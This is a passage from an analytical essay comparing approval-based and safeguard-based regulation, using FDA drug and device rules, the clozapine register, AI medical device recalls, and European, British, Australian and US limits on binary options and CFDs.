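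Estimates of the cost of developing a new drug vary widely. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, put the average at $2.6 billion, using confidential figures from ten large companies. Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020) used public accounts, mostly from smaller companies, and found a median of about $1 billion. Both figures include the cost of failed drugs and the returns investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. In the higher estimate, the returns lost by waiting make up nearly half the total. Neither figure measures the cost of complying with the law, because a company would need some trials anyway to learn which of its drugs work and to persuade doctors and insurers to use them.

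An approval can rest on less evidence than these sums suggest. More than two-thirds of the new drugs approved in 2024 relied on a single study, according to Stanford research reported in KFF Health News' *Many New Drugs Were Approved After Just One Study, Analysis Finds* (2026).

### The cost of keeping good drugs out

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case against the 1962 law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used data from before the law to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without it. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile in a libertarian magazine, he found that the law halved the number of new drugs introduced each year and doubled the cost of developing one, but did not reduce the share of drugs that were ineffective. Peltzman put the net cost at $300–400 million a year in illness and death that the missing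 drugs could have prevented.

His finding about ineffective drugs is his weakest. He relied partly on whether doctors kept prescribing a drug after they had experience with it, but doctors can mistake an ineffective drug for an effective one because many patients get better without treatment. The FDA later reviewed the effectiveness of drugs it had approved before 1962 on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, or nearly a third. Some of these may have sold poorly, so they did not necessarily account for a third of spending, but the old system did allow many ineffective products onto the market.

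Peltzman's estimate of the lost drugs has held up better, though some of the decline might have happened without the law. In the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain, where the American law did not apply. If American productivity would otherwise have fallen as much as Britain's, the law roughly halved it. The effect may have been larger, because Britain also tightened its rules after thalidomide.

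A later reform shows that a regulator can cut delay without lowering the standard of proof. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA had to meet review deadlines. Typical review times fell from about two years to about one. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved the equivalent of 140,000–310,000 years of life. It put the harm at no more than about 56,000 years, even if the reform was to blame for every unsafe drug that companies submitted under it and later had to withdraw.

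Philipson and colleagues produced these figures by estimating the economic value of selling the drugs earlier and converting it into years of life at $100,000 each, not by counting people who survived. A useless drug that sold well would therefore count as a benefit, as did a popular app that misused its users' data in the study of Android apps. The comparison still favours the reform by a wide margin, and it suggests that some of the losses an approval system causes come from understaffing rather than from the prohibition itself.

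The right standard of proof also depends on the disease. The FDA usually wants a trial in which a useless drug would have at most a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated the threshold that would minimise the total expected harm to patients from wrongful permissions and wrongful refusals. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, they would accept a 24–28% chance, because refusing a good drug would harm these patients much more than approving a useless one. For prostate cancer, which many patients survive for years, they would be stricter than the FDA and accept only 1.2–1.5%.

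But a looser threshold would let through many useless drugs. Suppose that 10 of every 100 drugs tested against a deadly cancer are effective. At a 2.5% threshold, about two of the 90 useless drugs would pass. At 25%, about 22 would, and they would make up more than two-thirds of the approved drugs. Patients and insurers would have to pay for them.

### The cost of letting bad drugs in

The painkiller Vioxx is the standard example of a wrongful permission. The FDA approved it in 1999 after a six-month review. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on an older painkiller, but Vioxx's maker, Merck, argued that the older drug protected the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, when another trial showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes, mostly after 18 months of use. Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated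 that it had caused 88,000–140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

Some harms are too rare for any realistic trial to detect. If a drug injures one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that none of the 3,000 people given it in a trial will be injured. Downing and colleagues (2017) found that 32% of 222 new drugs and biological medicines approved by the FDA from 2001 to 2010 later had a significant safety problem, typically first identified about four years after approval. Companies withdrew only three, and most of the other problems led to new warnings, which doctors could act on while still using the drug, so the 32% figure does not mean that the FDA was wrong to approve a third of them.

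Deadlines may have made the FDA more careless. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal. There were so few withdrawals that the true figure could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 28, and FDA staff replied that the link was not statistically significant after they corrected the data. But Downing and colleagues studied newer drugs with a broader measure of harm, and also found nearly twice the rate of safety problems among those approved close to a deadline. The 1992 reform probably did more good by funding reviewers than by setting deadlines.

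In 2007, after Vioxx, Congress gave the FDA more power to order safety studies and change labels once a drug was on sale. The law did not clearly speed up the discovery of problems. A review of 560 drugs, reported in AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*, found no overall change in the time to the first safety action, although some types of action came earlier.

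### Selling first and proving later

The FDA's accelerated approval process for serious diseases, which began in 1992, is closer to a safeguards-based rule. It lets a company sell a drug based on an early sign that the drug probably works, such as shrinking tumours. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the trial fails.

*FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) describes a drug that went through the whole process. The FDA approved Zepzelca in June 2020 because it shrank tumours in patients whose cancer had grown after chemotherapy. In the confirmatory trial, half the patients on Zepzelca alone had died by 8.7 months, compared with 10.7 months for patients on older chemotherapy. Zepzelca did cause fewer severe side effects, so some patients may have had an easier time on it. The FDA withdrew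 the 2020 approval on 30 September 2026.

Two studies by overlapping teams show how often this happens. Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, traced 167 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs from 1992 to 2022. Each approval covers one use of a drug, so a drug can have several. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, examined the trials behind the approvals that the FDA later made permanent.

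| Outcome by August 2024 | Approvals |
|---|---|
| Permanent, and the trial showed longer survival | 34 |
| Permanent, but the trial did not show longer survival | 68 |
| Withdrawn | 31 |
| Still waiting for an outcome | 34 |

Only one in five of these approvals had led to proof that patients live longer. The other permanent approvals may still have been justified, because a drug can control a cancer for longer or make patients feel better without extending their lives. But Tibau, Hwang and colleagues found that only 35 of the 102 trials reported on quality of life, and 14 of those showed an improvement.

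Companies have little reason to hurry a confirmatory trial once they are selling the drug, and patients who can get it from their own doctor may not want to join a trial that could assign them something else. Tibau, Cliff and colleagues found that failed approvals lasted a median of 3.8 years when a confirmatory trial was already under way at the time of approval, and 7.3 years otherwise. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that the trial be under way before approval.

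Withdrawals may already have become quicker. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that the typical time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years for approvals granted between 2013 and 2017. But part of this fall comes from the method, because a drug approved in 2017 could not have been followed for 9.9 years by 2024, so the slowest withdrawals among recent drugs were not yet in the data.

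*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) provides the best estimate of what early access achieved. They studied about 179,000 Medicare patients who took cancer drugs before confirmatory evidence was available. Compared with waiting for that evidence, early access added an estimated 76,164 years of life, or about 11 months for each patient whose drug turned out to extend survival. It also cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, and about 30,000 patients took drugs for uses that the FDA later withdrew.

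Three approvals, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, produced 68% of the gain. A regulator that waited for full proof would have lost nearly all the benefit of those three but avoided many disappointing drugs. The FDA could not have known exactly which approvals would succeed, but early results gave some indication. Tibau, Cliff and colleagues found that drugs with weak early results had more than four times the odds of withdrawal. Reserving early access for drugs with strong early results would probably keep most of the gain with fewer disappointments.

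The FDA also orders safety studies after ordinary approvals. Most run on time by the agency's own account, according to RAPS's *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*, but some stall, and a stalled study does little to protect patients. In 2021 the FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, over the objections of some of its experts, who thought the safety data were limited. The company had to run a study of 300 patients but had enrolled only 21 by autumn 2025, according to Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*. Meanwhile the FDA identified dozens of cases of liver damage with a possible or probable link to the drug, and it has proposed withdrawing the approval.

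### The clozapine register

Some drugs are too dangerous for ordinary sale but too useful to ban, so the FDA restricts how doctors and pharmacies supply them. Thalidomide returned under such restrictions in 1998, as a treatment for a complication of leprosy, with pregnancy tests and compulsory contraception for women who could become pregnant.

Clozapine had the same kind of programme for 35 years. It is the only drug approved in the United States for schizophrenia that other drugs fail to control, but it can destroy the white blood cells that fight infection. Within months of its launch in Finland in 1975, 17 patients had this reaction and eight died (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing*). When the FDA approved clozapine in 1989, it required patients to have regular blood tests to get the drug.

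The tests appear to have saved lives. Before monitoring was widespread, 35% of patients who developed the severe form of the condition died, according to the FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (2024). By 1997, with weekly tests, the death rate was 3%. Testing also finds cases that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, which lowers the death rate without saving anyone, but this is unlikely to explain a fall of that size.

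The paperwork around the tests is harder to defend. In 2015 the FDA merged the clozapine manufacturers' separate registers into one. Doctors and pharmacies had to be certified, doctors had to submit each patient's test results, and pharmacies needed authorisation before dispensing the drug. The new system had technical failures and long waits on its helpline. Patients who suddenly stop taking clozapine can relapse, so the FDA chose not to enforce the rules fully. In a correction to its briefing, FDA (2024) reported that 64,208 patients had received the drug through exceptions to the requirements.

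Weak enforcement gave the FDA some evidence of what would happen without the register. In two studies, new patients had medians of 2.1 and 3.1 blood tests a month in their first six months, instead of about four. Even so, the FDA's studies found very few deaths. Among 6,488 patients in the military veterans' health system, followed for up to 23 years, two deaths were probably due to the condition. That system may monitor its patients more carefully than others do, so its results may not apply elsewhere.

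The register probably also kept clozapine from people who needed it. Preusch and colleagues estimate that 20–30% of people with schizophrenia might benefit from the drug, while fewer than 10% generally receive it. PsychiatryOnline reported that the FDA's advisers voted 14–1 in November 2024 against making doctors and pharmacies document the tests. The agency removed the programme on 13 June 2025. FDA (2025) said that the risk remained and that doctors should keep testing at the same intervals. But psychiatrists now knew about the danger, which few had in 1989, so a system to make sure they knew was no longer worth the burden.

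The FDA was slow to reach this conclusion. It had relaxed enforcement in 2015 but did not announce a thorough re-evaluation until September 2023, according to the FDA's *Information on Clozapine* (2025). *Clozapine and Regulatory Inertia* uses the programme as a case study of rules that persist after the evidence has changed. The fear of blame that makes officials slow to approve a product can also make them slow to end a safety programme. The agency would have had to justify the register much earlier if it had carried an expiry date.

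Removing the register has not yet clearly increased clozapine prescribing. Preusch and colleagues found that the rate of new prescriptions rose from 9.9 to 15.0 per 10,000 patients a month after the FDA announced the change, and the share of patients on clozapine rose from 6% to 7%. But the average number of new prescriptions fell from 154 to 140 a month. The rate rose only because the number of patients in the database fell faster, possibly for reasons unrelated to clozapine. Patients still need frequent blood tests, and many doctors remain wary of the drug's other side effects.

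### When approval before use works

Approval works for medicines partly because the product stays the same. A company must specify what the drug contains and how to make it, so the pills a patient buys years later match those in the trial. The company needs the FDA's agreement to make any important change. A bank, by contrast, may retrain its credit-scoring software every few months, and makers of medical software also update their products. Evidence about last year's version may then be of little use in judging the current one. The regulator therefore has to approve each update, approve a process for making updates, or accept that its approval is out of date.

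The regulator also needs an outcome it can measure. Death is easy to record, but it can take years to show whether a drug delays it. Faster measures can mislead, as tumour shrinkage did with Zepzelca. A bank can see whether the people it lent to repaid, but it never learns whether those it refused would have. In a proper trial of scoring software, the bank would have to lend to some of the people the software would have refused, and somebody would have to bear the losses.

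Finally, the trial must resemble ordinary use. Patients often took Vioxx for longer than the people in its early trials, and ordinary clozapine patients had fewer blood tests than the label recommended. These gaps are serious, but at least most diseases do not change in response to the drug. Infections are an exception, because bacteria evolve resistance, and an antibiotic that passed its trial can stop working. Credit scoring has a similar problem. Once applicants learn which answers raise their scores, they can change their answers without becoming more likely to repay, which makes the software less accurate than it was in the trial.

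## Medical devices moved to lighter review

The FDA also regulates medical devices, but it requires clinical trials for very few of them. Since 1976 it has sorted devices into three classes by risk.

| Class | Example | What the maker must do before sale | Share of device types | Average cost of the FDA process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| III | Soft contact lenses for overnight wear | Win approval, generally with clinical evidence | 2% | $75 million |
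| II | Soft contact lenses for daytime wear | Show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one | 56% | $24 million |
| I | Tongue depressors | Register; about 90% of types need no review | 41% | No estimate |

These figures come from Parker Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators* (2025). The costs are from a 2010 survey of 204 mostly young companies, which had some reason to exaggerate them. Makers in every class must also follow general rules, such as those on labelling and manufacturing. The FDA puts markedly new devices in Class III by default, although makers have been able to request a lower class since 1997.

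Class II and Class III devices are both prohibited until the FDA permits them, one device at a time. Class II makers usually need much less evidence than Class III makers, because they can obtain what is called 510(k) clearance by showing that their device is similar to an existing one. Most Class I devices are regulated through safeguards, so when the FDA moves a type of device from Class II to Class I, it generally replaces a prohibition with safeguards.

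### More patents, products and firms

Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, studied 12 device types that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, and dozens that it moved from Class II to Class I, mostly in 1996 and 1998. Rogers mainly compared each type with two others that had similar numbers of patents or injuries beforehand but did not change class. Rogers also compared them with devices that treat similar conditions and with devices that the FDA moved later. For example, when the FDA moved daytime contact lenses to Class II, it left overnight lenses in Class III, and Rogers used those as a comparison. The groups had followed similar trends before the moves.

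Moving a typical device type from Class III to Class II added about 12 patents a year to the 8 or so it had before. Submissions of new devices to the FDA rose from about one a year to four. Some of these products already existed, and their makers had been waiting for a cheaper route to market. But patents rose gradually over several years, which suggests that firms also did new research.

Rogers reports a 600% increase in submissions from firms new to the FDA, from one new firm every 14 years to about one every two years for each device type. Among firms that had already dealt with the FDA, the least experienced increased their submissions by about 850% and the most experienced by only 50%. This supports Biber and Ruhl's argument that the fixed cost of permits favours incumbents.

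The moves from Class II to Class I had smaller effects. Patents rose by about 60%, but the increase was not statistically significant in the main comparison. Rogers reports that prices of medical procedures using the devices fell by 32%, but that figure is a change in logarithms, equivalent to a fall of about 27%. The fall was about 13% when professional medical coders, rather than a language model, matched devices to procedures.

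### Did patients get hurt?

Rogers states in the abstract that severe adverse events did not increase, but the results for moves from Class III to Class II are less reassuring. Before the move, a typical device type had one hospitalisation report every four years. Afterwards, it had about three more reports a year than expected from the comparison. All three comparison groups gave similar estimates, but only the main estimate was statistically significant. More patients were probably using the devices, so the risk to each patient may not have changed. Rogers could link only three of the 12 device types to insurance claims, too few to check whether it had.

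After devices moved from Class II to Class I, reported hospitalisations were 61–71% lower than comparison devices would suggest. But the estimated fall is 1.77 reports a year, and these device types had averaged only 0.14 a year before the move. The estimated fall can exceed the earlier average only because reports rose steeply for the comparison devices. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a response to an earlier version of the study, Matthew Fiedler says a likely reason is that the FDA's database started to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, just as many of the devices changed class. Rogers replies that reports from other sources also fell relative to the comparison devices, and that the devices that changed class later had about half as many recalls. Safety probably improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

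Rogers argues that safety improved because the makers became easier to sue. In the 1990s, a company could often defend itself in court by pointing out that the FDA had cleared its device. Companies lost that defence when their devices moved to Class I, and lawsuits can be very expensive. Stryker's settlement over its hip implants cost $1 billion. Large companies improved safety more than small ones, which fits the explanation, because a small company can escape the largest claims through bankruptcy. Rogers suggests requiring small companies to carry liability insurance, so that insurers have a reason to check their products.

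The FDA's decision in 2015 to move more than 200 device types to Class I helps to test this explanation. Most of the makers had already lost the legal defence, and Rogers found no significant change in injuries, as the explanation predicts. However, the main injury data end in 2019, which may be too early to show an effect, since the larger fall in the 1990s took five to seven years to appear. The earlier episode is also harder to interpret because the Supreme Court weakened the defence for Class II devices in 1996. Some makers might therefore have become easier to sue even if the FDA had not reclassified their devices.

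If Rogers is right, lighter review worked because injured patients could do some of the regulator's job by suing. A patient whose implant breaks has an X-ray and a surgeon to help prove it, but a borrower refused by faulty software usually has no such evidence. Liability would therefore probably discipline a bank less.

### Regulators choose which devices to move

When the FDA chose devices to move in 1998, it looked for types with no reported deaths in previous years, whose workings experts understood well, and whose makers were unlikely to introduce dangers that users would miss. The study therefore measures what happens when a regulator relaxes the rules for devices it already has good reason to trust, and its results cannot be used to predict what would happen if Congress moved every Class III device to Class II. Fiedler thinks the results for Class III are especially hard to generalise,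 because the devices the FDA moved differ so much from those it kept there.

Rogers tries to use age to identify other device types suited to lighter review. After a move, the share of reports that involved serious harm tended to fall for old device types and rise for new ones. The break-even point was about 30 years for moves out of Class III and 63 years for moves out of Class II. More than 80% of Class III types are over 30 years old, so Rogers sees many candidates. But the ages are rough estimates. In an alternative calculation using counts of serious events, the link with age was only marginally significant for Class III and not significant for Class II.

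Metal-on-metal hip implants show why a device type's age is a poor guide to its safety. Surgeons had used them since the 1960s, so makers could get new versions cleared by showing they were similar to older ones, even though the type was formally in Class III. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, began selling its ASR hip in the United States in 2005 without a clinical trial. The metal parts rubbed together and shed particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. By the time DePuy recalled the implant in 2010, about 93,000 patients worldwide had received one, and roughly one in eight needed another operation within five years. The FDA did not require full approval for such hips until 2016.

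When regulators clear an implant because it resembles an earlier one, small differences can add up. They may have cleared the earlier implant because it resembled another, so the newest can differ considerably from anything that researchers tested in patients.

Other research supports more testing for high-risk devices. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compared the United States with the EU, where makers needed less evidence. It estimated that American requirements were close to the level that maximises the combined benefit to buyers and sellers, and that the EU would gain from more testing. *Review Times and Adverse Events for Cardiovascular Devices* (Stern, Kramer and colleagues, 2017) found that high-risk heart devices with shorter reviews were more likely to have reports of adverse events. This is only a correlation, but it is similar to the pattern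 among drugs approved near a deadline.

### The first device of a new kind

The FDA also takes longer over unfamiliar devices. Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first device of a new kind spent 34% longer in the approval process than those that followed, or an extra 7.2 months. This implies a wait of about 28 months for the first device and 21 for later ones. Stern estimated that the extra delay costs at least 7% of what a company spends to bring a new high-risk device to market. Small companies were less likely to be first with a new kind of device, perhaps because they find the delay harder to afford.

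Stern found that approval times had little to do with how new the technology was. They fell considerably once the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device, so pioneers seem to wait partly because the agency has not yet decided what evidence it wants. Earlier studies had found that the first drugs of a kind had an advantage in approval, but Stern notes that drugs are "a relatively homogeneous category of products" with decades of regulation behind them, as quoted in FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*.

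A regulator could remove some of this delay by publishing its tests before the first application arrives, but that is hard when nobody has yet seen how the product fails. If it doesn't publish them, the first company to apply pays to help the regulator learn, and its competitors benefit.

### Agreeing future updates in advance

If each significant update to diagnostic software needed a new application, patients could be stuck with an inferior version while the FDA reviewed a better one. To avoid this, the FDA lets a maker submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make the listed changes without applying again. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* lists three parts of a plan: a description of the changes, the tests they must pass, and an assessment of each change's benefits and risks. The FDA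 proposed a framework for software changes in 2019 and issued final guidance on the plans in 2024, followed by a further version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some modifications still require a new application.

For example, the maker of Fibresolve, which helps to diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, retrained the software under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original product. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original targets for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. The developers had to test it on patients whose data they had not used in training and show that it was not meaningfully worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

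If each version were compared only with the last, instead of with fixed targets, small losses of accuracy could add up, as they can in clearance by similarity. Five updates that each lost two percentage points would lose ten in total. Fibresolve's fixed targets prevent this for patients overall, but its accuracy for a particular group could still fall slightly with each update.

Few makers used these plans at first. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 had one, about 17%. The low share is unsurprising because the final guidance appeared only in December of that year.

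### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

The number of AI-enabled devices authorised in the United States grew from fewer than 100 in 2018 to more than 1,247 by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. Nearly all were authorised through clearance by similarity, which does not require makers to test a device on new patients. Two studies have examined whether devices with less evidence are more likely to be recalled. A recall can mean either a correction or a withdrawal.

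Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled, mostly for diagnostic or measurement errors. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for all devices cleared by similarity, partly because many AI devices were too new to have had a late recall. After allowing for this, Lee and colleagues still estimated that 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year and another 3.1% over the next two years. Many faults therefore seem to appear soon after doctors start using a device, and more testing beforehand might have caught some of them.

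The second study's results are less clear. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical study and 7.8% for those without one. The gap shrank when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the devices. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. The uncertainty ranges, 1.2–12.7% and 1.6–16.8%, largely overlap.

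Hardware made a bigger difference. Devices that combined software with equipment had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone, so some "AI recalls" may have little to do with AI. Software alone may look safer than it is, because Lee and colleagues did not count any updates that fixed faults without being labeled recalls.

### The FDA's questions about generative AI

The FDA is considering how to regulate devices built on generative AI, which can give different answers to the same question. It published a discussion paper in August 2026. Under the approach described there, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, requirements would depend on how independently a device acts and how much its output matters to the patient's care. Devices would also undergo a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on the training of doctors, with benchmark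 tests followed by confirmation in clinical use.

These devices often depend on a general-purpose model from another company. If that company updates its model, the device may behave differently even though its maker has changed nothing. A change control plan cannot easily cover this, because the maker does not know what the other company will do. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) therefore discusses monitoring the underlying model as well as the device. It also raises questions about agentic AI systems and about files on general-purpose models that the FDA could keep for use in device reviews.

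None of this is policy yet. On its page about the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. Comments closed on 19 October. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported judging devices by their independence and the consequences of errors, but asked the FDA to refine the framework. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's priorities for guidance in the 2027 fiscal year.

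The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, as Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains. Accelerated approval of medicines similarly allows earlier sale in exchange for later evidence, which some drug companies were slow to deliver. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirmatory data. A maker that delayed its study would then lose the right to sell the device without the FDA having to prove it harmful.

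## Binary options banned, contracts for difference restricted

In 2018 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, banned the sale of binary options to ordinary customers but allowed the sale of contracts for difference with safeguards. These are similar speculative products, which firms sold mainly through online trading platforms, without advice. The two measures took effect a month apart. This is the closest thing to a side-by-side test of prohibition and safeguards, although ESMA banned the product it thought worse.

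### Two ways to bet on a price

A binary option pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens, and usually nothing if it does not. Suppose a customer stakes €100 that the euro will be above $1.10 in five minutes, and the firm pays back €180 if it is. If the chances are even, the customer loses €10 per bet on average, or €200 over an evening of 20 bets. To make money, the customer has to be right more than 55% of the time.

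A contract for difference (CFD) pays the customer the change in a price if it moves their way and charges them the change if it moves against them. The customer puts down a deposit, called margin, and gains or loses on a much larger sum. With leverage of 30:1, a €100 deposit gives exposure to €3,000, so a customer betting on a rise earns €30 if the price goes up 1% and loses €30 if it falls 1%. Some firms offered 500:1, which raises the exposure to €50,000, so a fall of 0.2% loses the whole deposit. If the price dropped 1% before the firm could close the position, the customer would lose €500 and could owe the firm €400.

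### Why ESMA treated them differently

ESMA's *Additional information on the agreed product intervention measures* (2018) gives the reasons for the ban on binary options. They have a negative expected return, so the more bets a customer places, the more likely they are to lose overall. The firm usually takes the other side of the bet and sets the price, which gives it a reason to manipulate the price at expiry or extend the bet by a few milliseconds. An ordinary option can protect an investor against a fall in shares they own, but a binary option's fixed payment is of little use for that. ESMA concluded that binary options met no genuine investment need and that a milder measure would not be enough.

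CFDs had many of the same faults. National regulators found that 74–89% of retail accounts lost money, with average losses of €1,600 to €29,000 per investor, and some firms profited when their customers lost. But a small group of customers had used CFDs for years, and much of the harm came from leverage, which a regulator can cap. For the same deposit, cutting leverage from 500:1 to 30:1 reduces the loss from a given price fall by 94%. A five-minute binary option has no comparable feature to limit, because the customer can lose the whole stake however small it is.

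ESMA therefore let firms sell CFDs to retail customers under five conditions.

| Safeguard | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Leverage limits | Offer no more than 30:1 on major currencies, 20:1 on other currencies, gold and major share indices, 10:1 on other commodities and indices, 5:1 on individual shares and 2:1 on cryptocurrencies |
| Forced closing | Close positions when the account falls below half the required margin |
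| No debt | Limit the customer's losses to the money in the CFD account |
| No bonuses | Offer no cash, gifts or other rewards for trading |
| Risk warning | Publish the share of its retail accounts that lost money in the past year |

In the example at 30:1, the firm would have to close the position after a price fall of about 1.7%, when €50 of the deposit was left. Before the rules, some firms let accounts fall to 30% of the margin or to zero, which left little or nothing to absorb a sudden drop.

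### What changed in Europe and Britain

The ban on binary options began in July 2018. Three months later, ESMA's *European Securities and Markets Authority Decision (EU) 2018/1466* (2018) reported few breaches and no new licences for firms selling them. By 2020, the EU generally had no licensed retail market for binary options, according to ESMA's *Technical Advice to the Commission on the effects of product intervention measures* (2020). The ban was meant to end that market, but customers may have taken their money to contracts for difference, betting sites or unlicensed sellers.

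For CFDs, *European Securities and Markets Authority Decision (EU) 2018/1636* (2018) compared August 2018, the first month of the limits, with August 2017. Customers had fewer accounts, traded less, had fewer positions forcibly closed and fell into debt less often. The share of profitable accounts fell slightly, which ESMA attributed mainly to the cryptocurrency boom of 2017. In later reviews, ESMA found that this share was broadly stable and that customers paid much less in trading costs. The safeguards therefore seem to have reduced the size of losses more than the proportion of customers who lost money. But these comparisons have no control group, and ESMA acknowledged that the markets and the mix of customers had changed.

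Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) permanently banned binary options in April 2019 and adopted permanent limits on contracts for difference (CFDs) that summer. It estimated that retail customers had been losing £1.07 billion a year on CFDs, and that losses fell by £77 million between August and October 2018, according to Finance Magnates' *FCA*, a trade press report. The FCA's *Restricting contract for difference products sold to retail clients* (2019) forecast savings of £267–451 million a year. The early fall is equivalent to £308 million a year, which is within that range. However, the FCA planned to judge its success partly by losses at British firms, and by that measure a customer who moved to an offshore firm and lost just as much there would count as an improvement.

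The FCA's *Regulator Assessment* (2019) estimated that about 100 firms would together lose £38.5–55.3 million a year in profits and have almost no compliance costs. Compliance costs were low because firms had already paid to adapt to ESMA's nearly identical rules. But the FCA estimated lost profits from analysts' forecasts made before and after ESMA acted, so it included the profits lost to the earlier rules while leaving out the cost of complying with them. Even the lowest estimate of customers' savings is almost five times the highest estimate of lost profits. Part of those savings is money that would otherwise have gone to the firms, so society as a whole gained less than customers did.

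### The Australian figures

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) restricted contracts for difference (CFDs) in March 2021 and banned binary options that May. ASIC reported that retail customers' net losses on CFDs fell 94%, from an average of A$372 million a quarter in the previous year to A$22 million in the first three months of the order. Over the first six months, it reported, losses averaged A$33 million a quarter, a fall of 91%. Losses must therefore have roughly doubled in the order's second quarter, to about A$44 million.

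Financial Newswire's *ASIC looks to extend retail CFD approach* reports that in the first three months the number of losing accounts fell by 45% and the number of profitable ones by only 4%. Half of all accounts made money, up from 36%. These changes imply that the total number of accounts fell by about 30%, so most of the fall in losses came from better results per account. Investor Daily's *ASIC extends CFD product intervention order* reports that forced closings fell by 87% over six months and negative balances by 88%.

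The order probably reduced losses substantially, since customers with less leverage have less exposure. But net losses are what the losers lose minus what the winners gain, so one good quarter for winners can sharply reduce the total. The comparison year began in the early months of the pandemic, when markets were unusually volatile. The customer base also shrank. Finance Magnates' *eToro Dominates Australia’s CFD Market* reports that the number of clients fell from an average of 515,000 just before the order to 119,300 a quarter in the 2024 financial year, partly because foreign clients went elsewhere. Their later losses do not appear in Australian statistics.

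### A leverage cap with a control group

The best evidence on leverage limits comes from the United States. In October 2010 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, capped leverage for retail currency traders at 50:1 on major currencies and 20:1 on others. European regulators set no cap at the time. Heimer and Simsek (2017), in *Should Retail Investors' Leverage Be Limited?*, compared 1,193 American traders with 1,479 European ones from May 2010 to April 2011. The two groups had similar experience and habits, and their trading had moved together before the cap. Brokers checked passports and bank accounts to sort customers by country, so Americans could not easily pass as Europeans.

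The cap reduced trading volume by 23%. Americans who used the most leverage had been losing 44% of their money a month, and the cap improved their monthly returns by 18 percentage points, about 40% of the loss. It had no significant effect on traders who used little leverage. Heimer and Simsek attribute most of the improvement to lower trading costs, because people who traded less paid their brokers less. In *Doing Less with More*, Heimer and Imas found that traders under the cap also became more willing to close losing positions instead of hoping for a recovery.

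The cap hurt brokers. Their spare capital fell by about 25% relative to firms that did not serve these customers. Of the roughly 25 brokers in the market when the rule began, only four survived to the time of the study, and the smallest went first. Some might have failed without the cap. The survivors did not charge customers wider spreads between buying and selling prices.

The CFTC had announced its plan in January 2010, and Heimer and Simsek found that the announcement alone changed neither trading nor losses. They take this as evidence that a limit works better than a warning. The finding is weaker evidence about ESMA's risk warning, which customers see whenever a firm advertises to them. The traders in the study had all joined a social network for currency trading, so they may not be typical. At least one large broker ignored the cap for several months, which probably made the measured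 effect smaller than the true one.

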